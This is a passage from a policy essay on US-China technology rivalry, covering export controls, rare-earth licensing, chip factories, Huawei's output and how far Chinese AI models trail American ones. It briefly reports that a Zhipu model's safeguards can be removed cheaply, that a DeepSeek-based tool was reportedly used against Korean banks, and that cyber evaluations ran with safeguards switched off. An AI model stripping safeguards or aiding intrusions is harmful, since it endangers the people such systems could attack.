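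The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List in 2025. This seems unlikely to effectively block American access to their models, though ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) claims it would. The list restricts what people send to a company, and downloading a file sends it almost nothing. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its weights. To stop such downloads, Congress would probably need to pass a law against downloading or using the models. Singh reports that a source at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear such a law.

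In November, the two House committees made narrower recommendations. They called for banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and for removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The committees studied Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three said they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text when used through their developers' online services.

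In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the committees' security case vague. The committees warn of problems that ordinary tests may miss, but he says this is true of any AI system. DoorDash, for example, already treats all model output as untrusted and checks it before acting on it. Uren worries more that American developers will lose the market, and he thinks Washington should support American open-weight models instead of only obstructing Chinese ones.

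The committees have stronger evidence on cyberattacks. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees cite press reports that someone broke into several large banks in South Korea this autumn using a Chinese testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

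These are good reasons to fear the models, but they do little to justify banning American companies from using them. Criminals would ignore a ban, and the South Korean attacker would have had the same tool. A ban would protect American users from hidden flaws in the models and from dependence on Chinese suppliers, but protecting them from attackers who use Chinese models mostly requires fixing the software they use.

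The worry about dependence on Chinese models has some basis, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best ones. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it. The company would fall behind as better versions came out, though this would harm it more slowly and less severely than losing magnet supplies harms a factory.

### An American supplier as a security risk

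The Pentagon used the 2018 supply-chain law against an American developer, Anthropic, before Homeland Security used it against DeepSeek. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

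Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over both. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the older law, which applies to sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law in a two-to-one vote. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions do not matter. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

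The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for a buyer. An officer who relies on a model needs to know that it will do the task, and Claude had refused some requests, although Anthropic later resolved those cases. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the classified version after delivery, which leaves a weaker concern about how the company trains and might update the model.

A buyer with that worry can buy from someone else. Designation goes further, because it stops defence contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some things, so on the court's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any of them as a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the law could now reach domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. This makes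 keeping safeguards a greater commercial risk, whatever one thinks of these particular ones, and it does nothing to hold back China.

### Chinese minerals and how a licence works

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, looks much like the American system. The commerce ministry lists goods with both civilian and military uses, and exporters need its permission to sell them abroad. The law also lets the government take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's interests.

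Suppose a German company wants Chinese magnets containing dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets keep their strength when hot. The Chinese manufacturer applies to the ministry with the contract and a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the magnets and for what. Officials have up to 45 working days and can ask for more information. They can approve the sale, refuse it or delay it. Beijing can thus reduce supply without announcing a ban, and its officials learn from the forms which foreign factories depend on which materials.

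China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences in August 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and infrared lenses. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, the ministry stopped nearly all sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. It also banned sales of any dual-use goods to the American military.

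China's leverage over supply varies a lot by material. It produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American buyers who lose access to Chinese antimony can look elsewhere, but they have almost no other source of primary gallium. Chinese officials also have a problem with diversion. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony oxide were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

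The rare earth licences that China introduced in April 2025 did more damage, because many motors, missiles and machines need small amounts of these metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. The United States has since looked for other suppliers. In October 2025 it signed a minerals agreement with Australia, under which each government promised at least $1 billion for projects within six months. That December it started Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supplies for the AI industry that Japan, South Korea and others signed. Such agreements can direct money to new mines and refineries, but these usually take years to open. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needed in ten months, which would be much faster than usual.

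### What China keeps out, and what it keeps in

China restricts American chips too. In 2023 its regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, saying the products had failed a security review. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones already installed in early-stage projects. These orders, along with the pressure on companies not to buy the H20 and the delays to the H200, amount to a partial ban on Nvidia's better products.

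Beijing says such measures guard against back doors, and American officials give a similar reason for removing DeepSeek. Both governments may be sincere, but fear of back doors can hardly be China's whole reason, since companies there have ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker cards, which could contain a back door as easily as an H200 could. Restricting only the stronger chips makes more sense as a way to save customers for Huawei and other domestic manufacturers.

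China also tries to keep technology and people at home. Since 2020, companies have needed approval to sell the recommendation methods behind apps like TikTok abroad. In 2023 China banned exports of some rare earth processing technology, which makes it harder for other countries to build refineries. In 2025 the press reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely. Officials seem to have concluded that licensing technology exports does little good if the engineers who understand the technology can leave. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, had broken the export rules.

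### The exchange of autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Any company at least 50% owned by listed firms would face the same restrictions as its owners.

BIS adds up the shares of all listed owners and covers a firm if they total at least 50%, so a firm with 49% listed ownership is not covered. If one listed company holds 30% of a firm and another holds 25%, the firm is covered. The rule also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of one firm, and that firm owns half of another, both are covered, although the listed company's indirect stake in the second is only a quarter.

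On 9 October China's ministry announced its broadest controls so far. It added five rare earths to its list, along with some processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. It also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad, as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule. If Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a covered product's value, a manufacturer in another country would need Beijing's permission to export it. The ministry would review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. It had probably prepared the measures earlier and chosen when to announce them, since ten days is a short time to draft them all.

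Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. On 9 November China also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 November 2026.

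Under the terms of BIS's suspension, the affiliates rule would return on 10 November 2026 if nobody acted. In September, the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS therefore extended its suspension to that date on 9 November, and China also extended the suspension of its October controls.

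| Measure | Suspended until | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions on the companies named on the Entity List |
| China's October 2025 controls | 10 January 2027 | Licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 January 2027 | Licences for all buyers, and the ban on sales to the American military |

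A week after the extension, BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Beijing thought this broke the deal. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials had already been complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly.

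China threatened countermeasures but has not yet imposed any. On 24 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing has the best chance of preventing further chip controls if it preserves its relationship with Trump, and that bringing back the rare earth controls would destroy the truce. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce runs out.

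### Security measures as bargaining counters

Subsidiaries of Entity List companies were presumably as dangerous in November 2025, when BIS suspended its restrictions on them, as in September, when it imposed them. BIS did not claim otherwise, and said it would keep evaluating the risks from these companies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no policy reason for the 2026 extension. The reason was widely understood to be the truce. Critics can fairly ask whether the government ever believed in the danger, since it suspended the restrictions in return for minerals.

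Trading away a control can also teach the other side to use pressure. China's rare earth measures got it a concession on technology, so it has good reason to keep the April licences and to threaten more. American officials also have a harder time persuading the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate. They are asking ASML to give up a large part of its Chinese business for security reasons, and Dutch ministers can see that Washington set aside one of its own security rules for a trade deal.

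Supporters of the truce can reply that minerals are a security matter too. A shortage of magnets for missiles would harm the military immediately, while the affiliates rule would have brought a modest benefit spread over years. Giving up that benefit to avoid the greater harm of a shortage may leave the country safer. Also, if a government would never lift a restriction, its rival has no reason to offer anything in return. The rule is only suspended, so BIS can bring it back by letting the suspension end.

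That defence works better for some controls than for others. Suspending a ban on gallium does little to weaken it, because American factories keep using the metal up and will need more when the ban returns, unless they have built up large stocks. Suspending a control on technology weakens it more, because unlisted subsidiaries can buy American goods for 14 months, subject to the ordinary licence rules, and will not have to return them in January. BIS estimated that the first year's suspension would save companies 245 licence applications. This number is small, but it leaves out the sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

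The measures each government refused to trade away are probably the better guide to what it considers essential. China suspended its general ban on three metals but kept the ban on sales to the American military. The United States suspended the affiliates rule but kept its limits on the most powerful chips, and tightened them during the truce. By this test, the affiliates rule served as a security measure for about six weeks and has mainly been bargaining leverage since. The test is imperfect because governments change their minds. Until December 2025, for example, Washington did not allow H200 chips to be sold to China.

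## Can each country make at home what it now imports?

A country that made its own advanced chips would be less vulnerable to a rival's export controls and under less pressure to relax its own security rules in exchange for supplies. The American and Chinese governments are both paying to develop domestic production. American companies design the best AI chips but depend on Taiwan to make most of them. China makes AI chips at home, but its factories lack the best chipmaking machines and enough memory chips, and Huawei's output is a few per cent of Nvidia's.

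### What a chip factory needs

An advanced chip factory needs hundreds of machines from a handful of suppliers, very pure gases and chemicals, engineers who have run such a plant before, and steady power. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023. A problem with any of these inputs can stop the whole plant. In 2025 a power cut at a gas supplier halted production at TSMC's Arizona factory for hours. TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers, and the site's quarterly profit fell by 99%, according to MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026), a Russian summary of industry reports.

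The owner also needs customers. The machines lose value even when idle, so a factory has to stay busy for years to pay for itself. MForum.ru also reports that TSMC's second factory in Japan fell behind schedule because orders were weaker than expected.

Orders also help a factory raise its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because engineers improve yield by processing many wafers, tracing the faults and adjusting the machines. Suppose it costs $12,000 to process a wafer that holds 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 80%, the factory gets 48 working chips at $250 each. At 20%, it gets 12 at $1,000 each and needs four times as much machine time for the same output.

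Large chips suffer most, because each one has more area for a defect to land on. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area A has none is

e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI (2026) illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, D is about 0.26, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. This probably explains why Huawei now uses smaller pieces of silicon in its Ascend AI chips. The 2025 model joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 model joins two of about 400. With D at 0.26, the yield of each piece would rise from 18% to 35%, so a wafer would give about twice as much working silicon.

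### What the CHIPS Act bought

The CHIPS Act provided $52 billion, of which $39 billion was for building and equipping factories and most of the rest was for research. The largest direct awards, all conditional on progress, were up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. The act also created a 25% tax credit on factory investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

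TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in 2020, two years before the act. Its plan has since grown to $265 billion for ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grant is only 2.5% of that sum, but the Biden administration awarded it for an earlier $65 billion plan for three factories. At the original rate, the tax credit on that plan could have been worth more than twice the grant. TSMC attributes the latest expansion to demand from American customers, and Trump has also threatened tariffs on imported chips, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the building the act caused.

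The credit probably did affect when TSMC began building its fifth phase. As Congress left it in 2025, the credit covered only projects that began construction by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on 4 December.

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that the company plans to start 3-nanometre production in the second factory in the third quarter of 2027, and 2-nanometre and 1.6-nanometre production in the third factory by the end of the decade. Apple's Tim Cook expects the site to make over 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors from there. Neither number measures how much AI computing power Arizona makes, since many small phone chips fit on one wafer.

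TSMC's Arizona plant works better than sceptics expected. The company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told Reuters that its yield was no worse than at the flagship factory in Taiwan (Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*). The plant made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of volume production. In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, estimated that chips cost 50% more to make in the United States. In 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said Arizona chips cost her company between 5% and 20% more. Her figure is based on what a customer pays, so it may not include costs that TSMC or American taxpayers absorb.

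Expansion now depends on things that take time to get, even with money. Huang named builders and infrastructure as limits. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese minister who visited the site in May heard about water, power, visas for foreign staff and the wish for Taiwanese chemical suppliers to set up there too.

### What still comes from Asia

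TSMC always starts its newest processes in Taiwan, where it is building 13 more factories, and moves them abroad later. UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says TSMC makes nearly all its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Nvidia's latest AI chip, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process, so TSMC cannot make it in Arizona until its second factory there opens.

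Packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, is a more immediate gap. When TSMC began making silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, the wafers still had to go to TSMC in Taiwan for packaging. MForum.ru reports that TSMC's first American packaging plant will not reach volume production until 2028. A blockade of Taiwan before then could therefore hold up AI chips whose silicon was made in Phoenix.

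American companies also buy most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad. Micron, the only American producer, had 18% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung. It makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Micron expects its first new factory in Idaho to start producing in 2027, and SK Hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028. The United States could plausibly make a complete AI chip domestically around the end of the decade, but that chip would still be several years behind Taiwan's best unless Intel catches up.

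### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company that still develops leading processes for making processors and runs them in its own factories. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10% of the company, at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion. The government paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet collected and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. By April 2026 the shares, including those the government had yet to receive, were worth about $36 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*.

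A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the deal. Court papers suggest that officials told Intel the 10% stake was not negotiable (TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026)).

The rise in the share price is good for taxpayers but doesn't show that the deal made the country more secure. Under the original award, Intel had to reach construction milestones to be paid. The new terms removed them, so Intel got its cash sooner and the government lost its main way of tying the payment to factories. In return, the government can buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority control of its manufacturing business, which makes a sale of the factories less attractive. The deal also gives the government a financial interest in one chipmaker while the Commerce Department decides which chips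 that company's competitors may export.

### Japan and Europe

Japan shows how hard it is to find customers for a second supplier. In 2022 large Japanese companies, with government backing, founded Rapidus to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027 with technology from IBM. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025. It also subsidises TSMC's factories in Japan, which compete with Rapidus for the same orders, and MForum.ru reports that large Japanese customers have come under pressure to choose Rapidus.

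The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 set out to raise €43 billion in public and private money and lift Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the EU's auditors cited a European Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7%. That year Intel cancelled the German factory that would have been the scheme's largest project.

### How many AI chips China makes

China began its main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (often called the Big Fund), in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, which together come to about $100 billion at today's exchange rate. That total leaves out cheap loans and local subsidies, and it is not directly comparable with American grants because the fund mostly buys shares in chip companies.

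Estimates of what this has produced differ widely. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish 200,000 to 300,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) used 400,000 as a middle case and 800,000 as a deliberately extreme one. Epoch AI now thinks the extreme case was about right. The Wall Street Journal's figures are close to Epoch AI's, according to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026).

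| Estimate of Huawei's output of AI chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Wall Street Journal | about 750,000 | about 1.5 million |

Counting chips overstates Huawei's share of computing power, because its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. The research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI chips among the 4 million sold in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. That is 41% of the units but a much smaller share of the computing power. Worldwide, Nvidia accounts for about half of all installed AI chips and as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity, according to an estimate in Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026).

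Epoch AI compares Nvidia's and Huawei's output by converting every chip into the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip equals about 3.9 H100s, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. That gives Nvidia 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000, less than 4% as much. McGuire's high case, with half a million more Huawei chips, also gave about 4%, so the estimates differ far more in the number of chips than in the gap in computing power.

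Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger than its chips' rated performance implies, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performed about 60% as well as an Nvidia H100, although its rated performance is about 80% of the H100's.

Huawei's output also includes a lot of foreign material. TSMC broke American rules by making nearly 3 million pieces of Ascend silicon for a front company in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 ban. Epoch AI thinks that stockpile will run out this year. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects in 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. The other 990,000 could use Chinese memory, though 750,000 of them have a slower kind instead of HBM. At about half an H100 each, these 990,000 chips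 equal roughly 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

### Why China cannot simply build more

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Its best process in volume production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that twofold lead until 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's yields are also well below TSMC's on comparable processes (*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026).

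Chinese manufacturers hope to make up for this with volume. The Wall Street Journal reported that they plan to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 by 2030. That would take a great many foreign DUV machines or good Chinese replacements.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in October that only 20 to 30% of its output met the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that the memory's performance was closer to the previous generation (summarized by the Russian technology site CNews). Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% in September, partly because of the cost of memory.

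CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. Its net profit was $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). A manufacturer earning that much from ordinary memory would be unlikely to fill its factories with a product that fails three times in four unless the state pressed it to. The same article found in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Ascend chips this year.

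China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* cites a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype in early 2025. They used parts from older machines, some bought at auction. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Beijing's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

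That is still far from a working factory. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, announced a light source of more than 15 watts, while commercial machines need roughly 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China is unlikely to have a machine fit for mass production within ten years. He notes in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated chip printing, never produced one. His scepticism deserves weight, but ASML's chief executive had also said that China would need "many, many years" to reach the point it has already reached.

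Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor silicon, which nearly doubles the transistors in the same footprint without needing an EUV machine. Export controls do not cover most of the equipment that bonds the layers, so China can import it. Huawei has begun with phone chips because a larger share of small chips work. If 70% of the phone chips in Epoch AI's example work, about half of all two-layer stacks will have two good layers. For chips of 800 square millimetres, where 12% work, fewer than 2% of stacks would. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser silicon.

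China would still be behind in AI chips in 2030 even if its production grew very quickly. In an Epoch AI scenario, Chinese companies raise HBM production eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei might then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Do the controls speed China's industry up?

Critics of the controls say they gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies could not. Nvidia says it had 95% of China's market before the restrictions, and IDC puts its share at 55% in 2025. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Bruegel argues that the controls and Beijing's support create a captive market for Huawei. Customers also improve the product. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips before release and did not give Nvidia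 or AMD the same early access. Epoch AI thinks such work could help Huawei's software catch up.

American rules were only part of the cause, because Beijing was also discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly described large AI users who refused Chinese chips as traitors.

McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, replies that extra customers are little use to a company that cannot make enough chips. He thinks the controls on machines have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres. He estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, is more optimistic and thinks Chinese chips are only two years behind, but he also told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint until 2028.

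The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Banning Nvidia's chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while banning sales of memory and chipmaking machines to China limits how many it can make. As long as Huawei sells everything it produces, more demand mostly raises prices. The recent price rises suggest this is happening, so the chip ban probably adds little to Chinese output now. Its effect could grow, since higher prices fund expansion and each new customer helps improve the software.

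The machine controls can also backfire in the long run. If ASML had been free to sell EUV machines to SMIC, Beijing would have had much less reason to spend years copying one. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, as the Big Fund shows, so the disagreement is about how much faster it is moving now, and in which parts of the industry.

Market shares and chip counts cannot settle this, because both sides expect the Chinese numbers to rise. Several other figures would help:

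- **Huawei's orders and prices if H200s arrive in large numbers.** If the chip ban is what sustains Huawei, both should fall. If supply is the limit, Huawei should still sell all it makes. The tens of thousands of H200s that have entered the mainland so far are too few for a test.
- **Yields at SMIC and CXMT.** Steady improvement on the machines they already have would weaken the case that equipment controls hold them back.
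- **The share of Chinese-made machines in new factories.** If output keeps growing after imports of foreign machines fall, China is replacing them. If growth stalls, the controls are working.
- **Total computing power made each year from Chinese silicon and memory.** This leaves out the foreign stockpiles that made 2025 look better than it was.

The companies disclose little of this. Huawei does not say who makes its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so outsiders have to take finished chips apart to find out where the parts came from.

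## Have the controls slowed AI development in China?

Any estimate of how much American chip controls have delayed Chinese AI depends on a guess about what Chinese developers would have built without them. That guess is easiest to make for chipmaking. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) assumes that SMIC would have received an EUV machine in 2019 and then bought many more, and that Beijing would have paid for the factories around them. SMIC would then have become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The essay is probably right that the controls set Chinese chipmaking back a great deal, because SMIC lacks an EUV machine and Chinese engineers have spent years trying to replace it.

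Tracing a model back to chips is harder, because a model also depends on its developers' skill, data and money. Analysts use indirect measures, each of which has more than one explanation. China's share of the world's compute has fallen to just over 5%, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the share might have fallen without any controls. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese companies also buy smuggled servers and rent chips abroad, which they probably wouldn't do if they had enough at home. This shows that they want more compute, as American developers do, but not how much better their models would be with it.

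The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous in early 2025 on H800 chips, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until October 2023. A small gap between American and Chinese models in 2024 or early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the current controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is the most relevant measure. Analysts express it in months by finding when an American model first did as well as a given Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. It finds that from 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

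The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model has an even chance on a task that matches its ability. From the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, CAISI estimates every ability and every difficulty together, then plots the abilities against release dates. By this method CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

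DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%, but tests that both models nearly ace can't show a large gap. On an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are more reliable because a developer cannot have trained on the answers. CAISI may have an interest in the result, since it belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

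The gap was smaller two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Zhipu model, from June, with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got similar results on cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, and warns that the results are not evidence about other abilities.

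| Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American, 2023 to 2025 | General index (ECI) | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | American government, five subjects | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | American government, overall | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | American government, cyber | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | British government, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
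| Best open-weight and best closed, since January 2026 | General index (ECI) | 4 months on average |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) claims that it "all but erased" the American lead, partly because it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of models at building web pages. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

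The two governments' testers found a much wider gap in cyberattacks. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is with abilities that ordinary customers cannot use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. That is plausible, because a distiller can get a public American model to write plenty of web pages but will have trouble getting it to write attack code.

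### An open-weight lag is not a Chinese lag

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This lag can change independently of the gap between China and the United States, though journalists can easily confuse the two because Chinese developers make most of the best open models. The open-weight lag would shrink if OpenAI published the weights of a stronger model, even without any progress in China, and it would grow if Alibaba and Moonshot stopped publishing theirs, even if their engineers were as good as before. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed.

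In the spring of 2026, the two gaps happened to be nearly the same. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, a little above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2. The first American model to beat Kimi K2.6's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

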